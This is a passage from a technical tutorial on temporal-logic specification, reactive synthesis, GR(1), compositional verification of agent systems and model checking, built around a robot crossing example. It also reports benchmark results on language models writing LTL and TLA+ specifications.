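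If an assumption is enforceable, ordinary tools can also find the agent's strategy. Aminof and colleagues prove that some agent strategy achieves a goal under an enforceable assumption exactly when some strategy realizes the implication from assumption to goal. However, a strategy can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose the environment sets y and then the agent sets x. The assumption is y → x and the goal is y → ¬x, both at the first step only. The environment must make y false to enforce the assumption, since the agent could otherwise make x false. Every agent strategy then achieves the goal. But a strategy that always makes x true does not realize the implication, because the implication is false when x and y are both true.

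The designer still has to decide how much to assume. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* takes an example from hardware design in which the environment sends requests and cancellations, and the agent, which moves first, issues grants. The agent must eventually grant every request, G (req → XF grant), and must not grant in the step after a cancellation or another grant, G ((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant). An environment that cancels all the time makes this impossible. Several assumptions might help:

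| Assumption | Assessment |
|---|---|
| G ¬cancel | Sufficient, but an agent built on it can ignore cancellations |
| GF ¬cancel | Sufficient, but restricts the environment even when there are no requests |
| G (req → F ¬cancel) | Not sufficient, because the only gap in the cancellations may come at the same step as the request |
| G (req → XF ¬cancel) | Sufficient |
| G (req → XF (¬cancel ∨ grant)) | Sufficient and weaker still, because a grant ends the environment's duty |

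Infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between the third and fourth rows, and in some problems there is no unique weakest one. The paper's algorithm starts from the game and removes as few environment moves as possible. It then requires the environment to take certain remaining moves infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to take them. Finding the smallest sufficient set of such moves is NP-hard, so the algorithm finds a set that would no longer be sufficient if any single move were dropped. A weaker assumption is usually safer because more real environments satisfy it, but the formula alone does not show whether the actual environment does.

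### The cost of finding a strategy

Synthesizing a strategy automatically can take a lot of computation in the worst case. For LTL, deciding realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. If the bound were exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps, a formula of length 10 could take about 10³⁰⁸ steps. In standard algorithms, one exponential comes from turning the formula into an automaton and the other from making the automaton deterministic. Aminof and colleagues show that checking whether the environment can enforce an assumption is just as hard. If the assumption and goal stay fixed and only the planning domain grows, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which is one exponential lower.

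De Giacomo and Vardi showed in 2015 that synthesis for LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces, is also 2EXPTIME-complete. The algorithms are simpler in practice, because the agent only has to reach an accepting state of a finite automaton. But the agent decides when a finite trace ends, which gives it a new way to break assumptions. For example, F ¬s → F m requires the robot to move at some point if the sensor clears at some point. If the sensor reports someone at step 0, the robot can stop immediately. F ¬s is false on this one-state trace, so the robot satisfies the formula without moving. Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, warn about such trivial solutions. They express the agent's objective in LTLf and the constraint on the environment in LTL over an infinite trace, so the agent can't break the constraint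 by stopping early. If the assumption stays in LTLf, requiring it to be enforceable is very demanding. An environment can enforce F ¬s only by clearing the sensor at step 0, because the agent might stop right afterwards.

Recent results show that synthesis can be much easier in practice than in the worst case. The 2025 edition of SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for synthesis tools, had 1,586 LTL problems. The best dedicated tool, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of them, with an hour and 160 GB of memory for each. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) gave the same problems to general-purpose reasoning models. The model had to write either a circuit that meets the specification or an environment strategy that proves it unrealizable. A model checker then verified the answer and returned a counterexample if it was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of corrections.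 With its reasoning switched off, it solved only 123.

A designer can now expect answers to many specifications that the older tools could not solve, although the worst-case bound still holds and the comparison does not equalise the computing resources used. The answers are reliable even though the language model may make mistakes, because the model checker verifies them. But it verifies them only against the specification as written, so given the faulty E → M, it would accept the robot that always moves.

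### GR(1), a cheaper form

Many designers avoid full LTL and write specifications in a fragment called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Each side has a condition on its initial values, safety rules about single steps, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. The last of these give the form its characteristic shape:

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₖ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

Here each aᵢ and gⱼ is a statement about one state. Bloem and colleagues solve such a game in a number of steps proportional to k · n · N², where N is the number of states and each step processes a whole set of states at once. This takes much less computation than general LTL synthesis, although N doubles with each added Boolean variable.

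The repaired robot specification already fits GR(1), because FG ¬m → GF ¬s is equivalent to GF (m ∨ ¬s). It has one recurring assumption, one recurring goal, GF m, and eight states. Bloem and colleagues also specify a lift that must serve every request. They assume that no one has pressed a button at the start, and that a request persists until the lift reaches the floor and then disappears. They need no assumption about what happens infinitely often. They also synthesized larger designs, including an arbiter that shares an industrial bus between devices. The main limitation of GR(1) is that it can't express some LTL requirements, including certain combinations of fairness conditions.

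GR(1) tools usually apply what Bloem and colleagues call strict semantics. The agent must obey its safety rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own, including at the current step. This is the "as long as" condition from the earlier table, and it rules out the robot that hits people and relies on a liveness assumption failing later. The agent can still miss its goals by making such an assumption fail, because the standard algorithm builds a strategy that either visits the goals in turn forever or eventually keeps one of the environment's recurring conditions permanently false.

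Conner and colleagues found synthesized robot supervisors that did the latter. A supervisor starts actions such as driving to a place or putting down an item, and each action then returns success or failure. A supervisor can't finish a task if an action always fails, so the designer has to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. A natural formula for this is GF (try → X done), where try means the supervisor starts the action and done means the action succeeds. But the formula is also true if the supervisor does something else infinitely often, such as logging a failure between attempts, so the action may still fail every time.

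The obvious repair lets the supervisor make the assumption false by choosing when to attempt the action. The repair adds a variable `owed`, which becomes true at the first attempt and stays true until the action succeeds, and assumes GF (`owed` → X `done`). If the supervisor stops trying after one failure, `owed` stays true forever and `done` can never become true, so the environment cannot satisfy the assumption. In a simulated delivery task, the synthesis tool returned a strategy that could enter a loop of three states with no finished state and no way out. The robot repeatedly tried to put an item down and never drove anywhere again. The strategy was formally correct because the supervisor had to make progress only if the assumption held.

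Conner and colleagues also tried moving the condition into the guarantee, as Abadi and Lamport advise. The supervisor then has to satisfy GF (goal ∨ failure), where failure is true whenever an action has just failed. This is equivalent to requiring GF goal if failures eventually cease, and it leaves no assumption for the supervisor to violate. They compared the formulations on six models, from a coffee machine to a quadcopter. Only this formulation, without the extra variable, produced executable controllers for all six under both ways of encoding the actions. However, if unreliable hardware keeps causing failures forever, the supervisor need never reach the goal, even if many actions succeed between failures.

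### Goals that no strategy can guarantee

Sometimes the designer cannot justify any assumption that would make the goal realizable. Suppose the designer can assume G (p → s) and G (m → X s), but not that the sensor will become clear infinitely often. M is then unrealizable, because the sensor may report someone for ever. Ordinary synthesis returns no strategy, even though some strategies are clearly better than others.

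Best-effort synthesis looks for a strategy that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it achieves the goal in every environment where the other does and in at least one more. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin proved in 2021 that a best-effort strategy always exists, and that finding one for an LTL or LTLf goal is no harder in the worst case than ordinary synthesis. If the goal is realizable, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that guarantee it.

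A parked robot never achieves M. The rule m = ¬s achieves M whenever the sensor reads clear infinitely often, so it dominates parking. An impatient robot might follow the same rule but also move after every thousand positive readings in a row. If the sensor is stuck on positive and the crossing is empty, the impatient robot achieves M and the patient one does not. If a person stands in the crossing for a thousand steps and then leaves, the impatient robot hits them, while the patient one waits and achieves M. Neither dominates the other, and both are best-effort among robots that read only s. The definition treats a collision and a failure to make progress as equally bad, because either one means the robot has not achieved M. A designer who considers collisions worse should require G ¬(p ∧ m) outright, which the robot can guarantee here, and apply best effort only to GF m.

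## Describing the agent's parts and how they connect

The rule m = ¬s treats the crossing robot as a single piece that reads its sensor and moves in the same step. A real robot has parts that exchange messages, which takes time. A specification of outward behaviour leaves out the parts and their delays, which usually helps because the designer can then rearrange the parts freely. But someone eventually has to choose the parts and show that together they satisfy the specification.

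Suppose the robot consists of a detector, a controller and a drive, each with its own input, internal and output variables. The detector outputs s. The controller reads `heard`, its own copy of the detector's report, and outputs `go`. The drive reads `order`, its copy of the controller's decision, and outputs m. Two formulas describe the links:

G (s ↔ X `heard`)

G (`go` ↔ X `order`)

Each connection sets the receiver's input to the sender's output from one step earlier. The controller follows the rule `go` = ¬`heard`, and the drive follows m = `order`. Nothing has arrived at step 0, so the designer initially sets `heard` to true and `order` to false, which keeps the robot still.

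Earlier, a robot that had to choose its move before seeing the current reading needed a sensor that reports anyone who will be in the crossing at the next step. With the parts wired like this, that sensor no longer gives enough warning:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the crossing (p) | no | no | yes | no |
| Detector reports someone (s) | no | yes | no | no |
| Controller has heard of someone (`heard`) | yes | no | yes | no |
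| Controller decides to move (`go`) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Robot moves (`order`, m) | no | no | yes | no |

The report reaches the controller at step 2, when the drive is already acting on the clear reading from step 0. The robot needs two steps of warning, one for each link, written as G (XX p → s). A designer could not have worked this out from knowing only that the robot moves after a clear reading.

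Splitting the robot up also lets the designer verify its parts by different methods. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) applies model checking only to the component that makes the decisions, and leaves the physical effects of its actions to a separate analysis of the control system. The model checking therefore guarantees what the system decides, but not what happens as a result. For the crossing robot, it could prove that the controller never decides to move after it receives a report of a person, but it would not rule out the robot moving because its brakes failed.

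### Traces as objects

Brazier, Jonker and Treur (2002), in *Dynamics and Control in Component-Based Agent Models*, define the behaviour of such a design by traces with composite states, in which the state at each moment is made up of the states of the parts. Treur and colleagues also developed the Temporal Trace Language (TTL), whose formulas can refer to a particular part, time and trace. In TTL,

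state(γ, t, input(A)) ⊨ φ

means that φ is true at the input of component A at time t in trace γ. Both γ and t are variables, so a formula can quantify over them, and it can also do arithmetic with times. The link from the detector to the controller becomes

∀γ ∀t: state(γ, t, output(detector)) ⊨ s ↔ state(γ, t + 1, input(controller)) ⊨ s

The controller's copy of s doesn't need a name of its own any more, because the formula states where to look.

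LTL can express this link just as well. What LTL can't do is compare two traces, and some natural requirements on an agent are comparisons. For instance, the controller's decisions should depend only on what it has been told:

∀γ₁ ∀γ₂ ∀t: if the controller's input is the same in γ₁ and γ₂ at every time up to and including t, then its output at t is the same in both.

A controller that uses p, which the robot cannot sense, violates this requirement. On some pair of traces, it receives the same reports but decides differently because a person is in the crossing on only one of them. The requirement also rules out a controller that decides by tossing a coin.

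No LTL formula expresses the requirement. If one did, a set of traces would meet the requirement exactly when every trace in the set satisfied the formula. A set with just one trace always meets the requirement, since the trace agrees with itself. The formula would therefore be true of every trace, and every set of traces would meet the requirement, including those with the cheating controller. Treur and colleagues use comparisons mainly for agents that adapt. For example, if an agent has better experiences with a supplier in one history than in another, it should trust the supplier at least as much in the first.

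TTL is too expressive to have a general decision procedure. In practice, software evaluates TTL formulas on a finite collection of traces from simulations or from observing a real system. This can find violations but can't rule them out on traces outside the collection. HyperLTL, a later extension of LTL, adds quantifiers over traces but not TTL's arithmetic on times. Model checkers can handle HyperLTL for finite models, though this often takes considerable computation.

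### What each component has been told

The variable `heard` is either true or false, even at step 0, when the controller has heard nothing. The logic in Engelfriet, Jonker and Treur's *Compositional Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Temporal Multi-Epistemic Logic* can represent missing information. Every component has three stores of information, one at its input, one inside it and one at its output. Formally, a store is the set of truth assignments that the information so far has not excluded, and the component has φ there if φ is true in all of them. The formulas in(A, φ), int(A, φ) and out(A, φ) mean that component A has φ at its input, inside it and at its output, respectively. If in(A, φ) and in(A, ¬φ) are both false, then φ is unknown at A's input.

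This is knowledge only in the sense of stored information, which can be wrong. (Logics that define knowledge by the states an agent cannot tell apart work differently.) A link now looks like this:

G (out(detector, clear) → X in(controller, clear))

Engelfriet and colleagues write their links from the receiver's side, using an operator Y for "at the previous step", but the content is the same.

The arrow runs only one way, so the formula leaves open what the controller has when the detector sends nothing. DESIRE, the design method that Engelfriet and colleagues have in mind, assumes that information persists until something changes it. They express this in ordinary logic by a "temporal completion" of the rules. For this link, the completed formula makes in(controller, clear) true exactly when one of two things holds:

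- the detector put out "clear" at the previous step;
- the controller already had "clear", and the detector did not put out "not clear".

If the detector fails after reading clear, the controller therefore keeps that reading forever, and the robot drives based on it. To prevent this, the designer has to write a rule that withdraws the reading, since the paper requires an explicit rule wherever information should not persist. In the paper's example, a rule withdraws the conclusion that an object is a sphere once the views that supported it no longer hold.

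### Two agents and one object

Engelfriet and colleagues work through an example with two agents, A and B, and an object that neither can classify alone. A sees the object only from below and B only from the side. If A sees a circle, the object could be a cylinder or a sphere. If B sees a square, it could be a cylinder or a cube. Each agent has a rule for combining the two views, which lets it conclude that the object is a cylinder if it looks like a circle from below and a square from the side.

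The designer describes the system at three levels. At the top, S is a single component whose visible output is a classification. One level down, S consists of the agents A and B and the external world, which is also a component with an input and an output. At the lowest level, each agent has four parts: one manages its interaction with the world, one manages its communication with the other agent, one controls its attitude, such as whether it takes the initiative, and one classifies objects.

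A is pro-active, meaning that it acts without prompting, and B is reactive. The properties that make the system succeed are as follows:

| Component | Property |
|---|---|
| S | For every object type, S eventually concludes that the object is of that type or that it is not |
| A | A eventually asks to observe its own side |
| A | A eventually asks B for B's view |
| A | If A has answers about every shape for both views, it eventually concludes for or against every object type |
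| B | If B receives a request for its view, it eventually sends A a positive or negative answer |
| World | If the world receives a request for an observation, it eventually returns a positive or negative result |

In the notation above, B's property for each shape r, leaving out the sender and addressee, is

G (in(B, request r) → (F out(B, r) ∨ F out(B, ¬r)))

The links carry outputs to inputs one step later and relabel them. For example, A outputs a message marked "to be communicated to B", and B receives it marked "communicated by A".

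A typical run shows how the properties fit together. If every component responds one step after it receives something, it goes like this:

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A puts out a request for B's view and a request to observe its own side |
| 1 | The requests reach B and the world |
| 2 | B asks to observe its side, and the world returns "circle" for A |
| 3 | B's request reaches the world, and "circle" reaches A |
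| 4 | The world returns "square" for B |
| 5 | "Square" reaches B |
| 6 | B puts out "square" for A |
| 7 | "Square" reaches A |
| 8 | A puts out "cylinder" |
| 9 | S puts out "cylinder" |

The proof follows the same route without counting steps. It starts with A's unprompted requests, which the links deliver. The properties of B and the world ensure that answers come back. A then has both views, so it reaches a conclusion, which a last link makes the output of S.

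A's own properties must also be proved from the properties of its parts. The part that controls A's attitude eventually outputs "pro-active". A link carries this to the part that handles communication, which eventually produces a request whenever it receives "pro-active". Another link carries the request to A's output. The same argument, applied to the part that handles interaction with the world, shows that A makes an observation unprompted.

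Splitting A into its parts also changes the timing. Between steps 7 and 8, B's answer must now enter the communication part, leave it as new information about the world, enter the classifier, leave as a conclusion and reach A's output, which takes five steps instead of one. The proof still holds because its properties use F ("eventually"), but a property requiring A to answer at the next step would no longer hold.

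Engelfriet and colleagues allow a component's properties to mention only its own input and output. This keeps each proof small and lets a designer replace a part without redoing the proofs above it, as long as the new part has the same properties. It also limits what the properties can require. S succeeds if it reaches a conclusion, correct or not, and a world that always returned false observations would still satisfy the world's property. To require a correct answer, the designer would have to add the object's real type to the vocabulary of S.

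B's property requires it to answer every request, but B has to look at the object first, which it can do only if the world responds. B's parts alone therefore can't guarantee the property. A more careful version would require B to answer A if the world answers B.

The printed links from A's world-interaction part to its classifier store A's observations as B's view, apparently because of a typing error. As written, these links would never give the classifier A's own view. If A saw a circle and B reported seeing no circle, the classifier would have contradictory information about B's view and none about A's. An attempt to prove A's property from these links would fail there, so the method is at least good at finding this kind of mistake.

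### Who has to take the initiative

Each agent can be pro-active or reactive in observing, communicating and reasoning, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of agent and 8 × 8 = 64 pairs. Engelfriet and colleagues describe only the pair in which A is pro-active and B is reactive, but they report that Jonker and Treur verified all 64 pairs in an earlier study.

In a simplified version of the example, every agent observes and answers when asked. Without being asked, a pro-active observer also looks at its own side, and a pro-active communicator requests the other agent's view. Only a pro-active reasoner classifies the object, because no agent asks for a classification. An agent therefore reaches a conclusion if it reasons and communicates pro-actively and has its own view, either because it observes pro-actively or because the other agent has asked for that view.

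| Who asks unprompted | Pairs | Successful pairs | What else success requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 16 | 12 | At least one agent reasons pro-actively |
| One agent | 32 | 8 | The agent that asks also observes and reasons pro-actively |
| Neither agent | 16 | 0 | Nothing helps |

So 20 of the 64 pairs succeed. If pro-active communicators also volunteer what they have seen, 24 do, because an agent that observes but doesn't reason can then pass its view to one that does. These counts depend on the simplified rules and may differ from those for Jonker and Treur's design. But under any similar rules, two agents that only respond will wait for each other forever, even though both are fully cooperative.

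### When separate proofs add up

The designer proves each component's properties from its wiring and the properties of the parts one level down. The whole design has the required property only if these separate proofs remain valid when all the rules are combined. Engelfriet and colleagues show that they do if the logic is transitive as well as reflexive, so that anything that follows from proven properties also follows from the original rules. Ordinary logic has both features and is therefore also monotonic, meaning that extra premises never invalidate a conclusion.

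Reasoning by default persistence is different. A proof may conclude that the controller still has a clear reading because none of the rules considered so far changes it, but another component may have a rule that does. Completing the rules, as above, avoids this problem by turning persistence into ordinary formulas, but then all the rules that can set a given piece of information must belong to one component.

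For example, suppose the robot has a front and a rear detector, either of which should be able to set `heard`. Ignoring persistence, if the designer completes their links separately, one formula makes `heard` true exactly when the front detector has reported someone, and the other makes it true exactly when the rear detector has. Together, the formulas unintentionally force the two detectors always to agree. If the designer instead completes the links together, `heard` is true when either detector has reported someone, as intended.

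Brazier, Cornelissen and colleagues went beyond the toy example in *Compositional Verification of a Multi-Agent System for One-to-Many Negotiation*, where they applied the method to agents that negotiate over electricity use. They also remark that designers hardly ever verify multi-agent systems in practice.

### Components that rely on each other

In the classification example, A relies on B and B relies on the world, but the world doesn't rely on a guarantee from either of them. Often the reliance is mutual, because each component guarantees something only if its environment behaves as assumed, and the other components are part of that environment. Abadi and Lamport use two examples to show that such circular reasoning is sound in some cases but not others.

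Two components are connected so that each receives what the other sends. Component 1 guarantees that it never sends a 1, assuming that it never receives a 2. Component 2 guarantees that it never sends a 2, assuming that it never receives a 1. Each component's guarantee is the other's assumption. Neither forbidden message is ever sent, because some component would have to send one first, breaking its guarantee even though its assumption had held until then.

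The same reasoning fails if "never" is replaced with "eventually". Component 1 then guarantees that it eventually sends a 1, assuming that it eventually receives a 2, and component 2 guarantees the reverse. If each component waits to receive before it sends, both meet their specifications, but they do nothing when connected. There is no first failure because both guarantees are liveness properties. Two robots at opposite sides of a narrow crossing have the same problem if each waits for the other to go first, as do two agents that each wait for the other's view before sending their own.

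The argument about "never" also explains why Abadi and Lamport later required a guarantee to hold one step longer than its assumption. If both components send their forbidden messages in the same step, each guarantee has held for exactly as long as its assumption, so neither component has violated its specification under the weaker "as long as" condition. The stronger condition rules this out. If both assumptions have held so far, both guarantees must also hold at the next step. Each component's guarantee is the other's assumption, so both assumptions hold at that step too, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

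Abadi and Lamport's general theorem requires the assumptions to be safety properties. The guarantees may include liveness, but a proof that the assumptions hold can use only the guarantees' safety parts. For two components, let E be the assumption about the outside world, and let Eᵢ and Mᵢ be the assumption and guarantee of component i. If E together with the safety parts of M₁ and M₂ implies E₁ and E₂, then the components together guarantee M₁ ∧ M₂ whenever E holds.

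Without a further condition, this rule would prove false conclusions. Suppose two robots each have the same property P, that they never collide, as both assumption and guarantee. Every robot satisfies "if P then P", even one that drives straight at the other, so the rule would wrongly conclude that they never collide. The theorem therefore requires the safety part of each guarantee to constrain only that component's own steps. P fails this requirement because either robot can cause a collision. The designer has to divide P into a separate guarantee for each robot, for instance that it enters the crossing only while it holds a token and never takes the token from the other.

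A designer who needs a liveness assumption can usually move it into the guarantee, as the previous section described. Component 1 then has no liveness in its assumption, and its whole guarantee is "If I eventually receive a 2, I eventually send a 1." Combining this with the matching guarantee of component 2 yields two implications, both true when neither component ever sends anything, so the theorem no longer implies that messages will be sent. To guarantee that, at least one component has to send unconditionally, like A in the classification example. Abadi and Lamport also mention two earlier rules that handle liveness assumptions directly, but these need either an explicit induction or extra assertions that break the circularity.

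In *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, Lamport (1997) concluded that reasoning about components separately is "of little use". This objection is strong when one person has the specifications of all the parts, because they can join the formulas and prove the result directly, without inventing an assumption for every component. The case for separate proofs is stronger when different people build the parts, or when a designer expects to replace one of them. A robot maker who buys a new detector every year may prefer not to redo the whole proof each time, although someone must still show that the new detector has the old one's properties.

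### Specifications that run

A designer can also learn about a set of parts by running their specifications. To do this, a computer must be able to work out from the formulas what to do next. A requirement such as GF m isn't enough, because it holds on countless traces and gives no basis for choosing one.

LEADSTO, which Treur and colleagues designed for simulation, solves this by allowing essentially one kind of rule. Such a rule has the form

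α ↠ β, with timing parameters e, f, g and h

and means that if α holds throughout an interval of length g, then after a delay between e and f, β holds throughout an interval of length h. The software starts from given conditions and applies the rules as time advances. For example, the crossing robot might have the rule that if the sensor has been clear for 2 seconds, then after a delay of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds the drive runs for 1 second. The rule makes it easy to see how much warning the robot needs. It may still be moving 1.3 seconds after the clear interval that set it off, so the sensor has to report people at least that early.

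Every LEADSTO rule translates into TTL, but most TTL formulas have no LEADSTO equivalent. A LEADSTO rule cannot require that something eventually happen without setting a time limit, leave the choice between two outcomes open, or compare two traces. Designers therefore often write the parts in LEADSTO, simulate them to generate traces, and use TTL to check whether those traces meet the requirements.

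The executable rules of Engelfriet and colleagues have a similar restriction. Their conditions can refer to the past and present, but each conclusion sets one piece of information to true, false or unknown at the present step. B's promise to answer eventually therefore can't be one of these rules and has to be proved as a property of them.

Concurrent MetateM, by Michael Fisher, keeps more of temporal logic. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, lists it among agent programming languages, and a MetateM program is indeed a specification that runs. Each agent declares which messages it accepts and which it can send, and has rules of the form

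condition on the past → requirement on the present or future

At every step, the agent finds the rules whose conditions its history satisfies and tries to make their requirements true. If a requirement has the form F m, the agent makes m true as soon as it can and carries the obligation forward until then. With the rules "if someone pressed the button at the previous step, eventually move" and "if the sensor reported someone at the previous step, do not move now", the robot remembers the request until the sensor reports no one, and then moves.

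In principle, rules of this form can express everything that LTL can, but the agent doesn't check ahead for conflicts between them. For example, a further rule might say that once the robot has started to cross, it must also be moving at the next step, so that it doesn't stop halfway. If the robot starts after a clear reading and the sensor reports someone during that same step, then at the next step one rule requires the robot to move and another forbids it. A program could undo a purely internal choice and try again, but the robot is already in the crossing. A synthesis tool would have checked for this case in advance and reported that the rules were unrealizable, whereas a MetateM agent reaches the conflict only while it is running.

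Engelfriet and colleagues point out two further limits of Concurrent MetateM compared with their own logic. Its agents can't contain other components with interfaces of their own, so a proof must always cover the whole system at once. Its states also have only two truth values, and anything not known to be true counts as false. So if a robot's controller has received no information about a crossing, it treats the crossing as empty if it stores "someone is in the crossing", but keeps the robot still if it stores "the crossing is clear" instead.

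## Checking the specification and then the design

A model checker checks whether a design satisfies a set of formulas. If a formula is wrong but the design satisfies it, the tool still reports success. The designer therefore needs to check that the formulas express the intended requirements before checking the design against them.

### Formulas that pass for the wrong reason

Wayne's *Modeling Adversaries with TLA+* describes a controller that must bring a number x between 0 and 10, such as a temperature, into the range 2 to 4 and keep it there. At each of its steps, the controller adds 1 if x is below 3 and otherwise subtracts 1. The requirement, FG (2 ≤ x ≤ 4), holds when the controller acts alone. Wayne then adds a world that can set x to any value from 0 to 10 at any step. The requirement now fails, and the model checker returns a trace on which x alternates between 0 and 1 forever because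 the world resets x to 0 each time the controller raises it to 1.

Wayne therefore weakened the requirement: if the world acts only finitely often, x eventually settles in the range. The model checker accepted this, but Markus Kuppe, the tool's head developer, pointed out that it would also have accepted "if the world acts only finitely often, then false". The world can set x to any value, so every controller step, such as lowering x from 7 to 6, also counted as a world step. The controller never stops, so the condition "only finitely often" was never true. This made the implication vacuously true, meaning that it held whatever was on the right because its left side was false. Wayne fixed it by counting only the world's steps that the controller could not have made. The new formula also passed, so his original conclusion was right, although the first check had given no evidence for it.

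Kuppe's trick works for any implication, and similar tests catch other mistakes:

| Mistake | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The left side of an implication is never true | The formula passes | Replace the right side with "false" and expect a failure |
| The assumptions contradict each other | Every formula passes, even a formula and its negation | Check that events which should be possible never happen, and expect a failure |
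| The requirement is too weak | Faulty designs pass too | Break the design on purpose and expect a failure |

Contradictions can be hard to spot when they affect only some traces. Suppose the designer of the crossing robot assumes G (p → s), that the sensor reads clear at least once in every ten steps, and that anyone who enters the crossing stays for at least twelve. Each assumption is plausible, but together they prevent any history in which someone enters from continuing forever. The model contains only infinite traces, so the crossing stays empty on all of them, and every robot satisfies G ¬(p ∧ m). A designer can detect this by checking G ¬p, which should fail because people do use crossings. Some model checkers also report deadlocks, which are reachable states with no next state.

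To test whether the requirements are too weak, the designer can replace the rule m = ¬s with faulty ones. A robot that always moves violates G ¬(p ∧ m), and one that never moves violates GF ¬s → GF m, as they should. But a robot that moves at only one clear reading in every thousand satisfies both formulas. The designer has to decide whether such a robot is acceptable or the specification needs a deadline.

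### How people misread temporal formulas

These tests cannot catch every formula that doesn't mean what its author intended. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens. They began the project after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it.

Ninety students on a logic course wrote LTL questions in 2020 and answered each other's. The researchers picked the questions that had revealed the most misconceptions, tidied them, and gave them to three further groups. The table shows how many of the answers were wrong.

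| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |

These error rates are probably higher than for ordinary formulas, since the questions were chosen to expose mistakes and the 57 students had instructions to check only their syntax. Still, the researchers, who had all seen LTL before, got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong.

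The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out G. Someone who writes s → ¬m instead of G (s → ¬m) constrains only step 0, so the formula allows the robot to drive at people from step 1 onwards. When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students thought that φ U ψ could be true even if ψ never happened. They would expect ¬m U ¬s to allow a sensor that never clears. Some people also assumed that a variable keeps its value unless a formula changes it, as in a programming language.

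Another common mistake was to write (G red) U ¬red for a light that stays red until it goes off. This formula is true of any trace on which the light is off at step 0, because the left side of U then doesn't have to hold. Greenman and colleagues wrongly call it unsatisfiable.

Judging traces was easier than writing formulas. The 57 students gave 513 answers about whether a given trace satisfied a formula, and the researchers found misconceptions in 64 of those answers. A designer can therefore write down a few acceptable and unacceptable traces before writing the formula, then check that the acceptable traces satisfy it and the unacceptable ones don't.

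### Formulas written by language models

Language models can also write specifications, and they usually get the syntax right more often than the meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote valid problems in the planning language PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of them matched the description. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. The survey also reports that leading models write well-formed LTL formulas more than 90% of the time, but it gives no comparable figure for how often those formulas have the intended meaning.

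In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) report more detailed results for TLA+, Lamport's specification language based on TLA. They collected 205 specifications and tested 30 models on 26 of them. GPT-5 wrote a specification that parsed in all 26 cases, but only 7 passed the model checker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each wrote 3 that passed, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o each wrote 1. Specifications from the 25 open-weight models passed 8.6% of the time with the best of four prompt styles and never with the other three. The zeros are weak evidence about the models, because the study attributes at least 97% of those failures to problems with the test set-up.

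Even when a specification passes the model checker, that may show little about its quality. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 specifications each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and 30 of the 300 passed. Nine of the 30 described systems that never leave their initial state, and another nine were checked only for whether their variables had values of the right type, which leaves 12, or 4% of the total. On the other hand, 64% of the failures were well-formed specifications whose names did not match the test's configuration file. Giving the models the names raised Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate from 16% to 26%. The basic pass rate therefore counts some empty specifications as successes and some reasonable ones as failures.

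A stricter test is to compare a specification with a working system. *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?*, a SIGOPS article from May 2026, reports results for eleven models, including Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the code of eleven systems. The testers recorded the systems running and checked whether each specification allowed the recorded steps. The models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on this comparison. Many had reproduced a textbook version of the protocol. In ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, a server's new vote replaces its old one. A Claude Sonnet specification kept both votes, so it could reach states the real system never enters.

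Agents that can read the code and run the tools do much better. Specula, a specialised agent built by the same team as the benchmark, got full marks on the comparison with recorded steps and on the systems' required properties. Language models with the right tools can therefore already model existing systems well. But the designer of a new robot has no recordings to compare with, and recordings of an old robot would show only what it did, which may not be what it should have done.

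### Searching every reachable state

Once the formulas seem right, the designer can check the design. For example, suppose the robot follows the rule m = ¬s on a shared clock where the world moves first, under the assumption G (p → s). At step 0 the crossing is empty and the sensor is clear, so the robot moves and the initial state is {m}. The model checker keeps a list of states it has found but not yet explored. It takes one state at a time, computes every possible next state, and adds any new ones to the list.

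| State explored | Possible next states | New states |
|---|---|---|
| {m} | {m}, {s}, {p, s} | {s}, {p, s} |
| {s} | {m}, {s}, {p, s} | none |
| {p, s} | {m}, {s}, {p, s} | none |

The list is now empty, so only three states are reachable. None contains both p and m, which proves G ¬(p ∧ m) for traces of any length. If the designer drops G (p → s), a fourth state, {p, m}, can follow {m}. The model checker then returns the counterexample trace {m}, {p, m}, in which the robot keeps moving when someone steps out and the sensor misses them.

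Checking liveness needs a different search, because no single state violates it. In a finite model, if any trace violates an LTL formula, so does some trace that ends by repeating a loop forever. A counterexample to GF ¬s → GF m needs a loop that contains a clear reading but no move. The robot has no such loop, since {m} is its only reachable state with a clear sensor. A parked robot has one, because it can stay in { } forever.

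The model checker can also find the timing problem from the previous section, in the robot with a separate detector, controller and drive. The variables `heard` and `order` add two bits of memory, and the number of reachable states rises from 3 to 12. G ¬(p ∧ m) now fails even with a sensor that detects everyone:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the crossing (p) | no | no | yes |
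| Detector reports someone (s) | no | no | yes |
| Controller has heard of someone (`heard`) | yes | no | no |
| Robot moves (`order`, m) | no | no | yes |

The designer can see the delay from the counterexample without having to work it out by hand.

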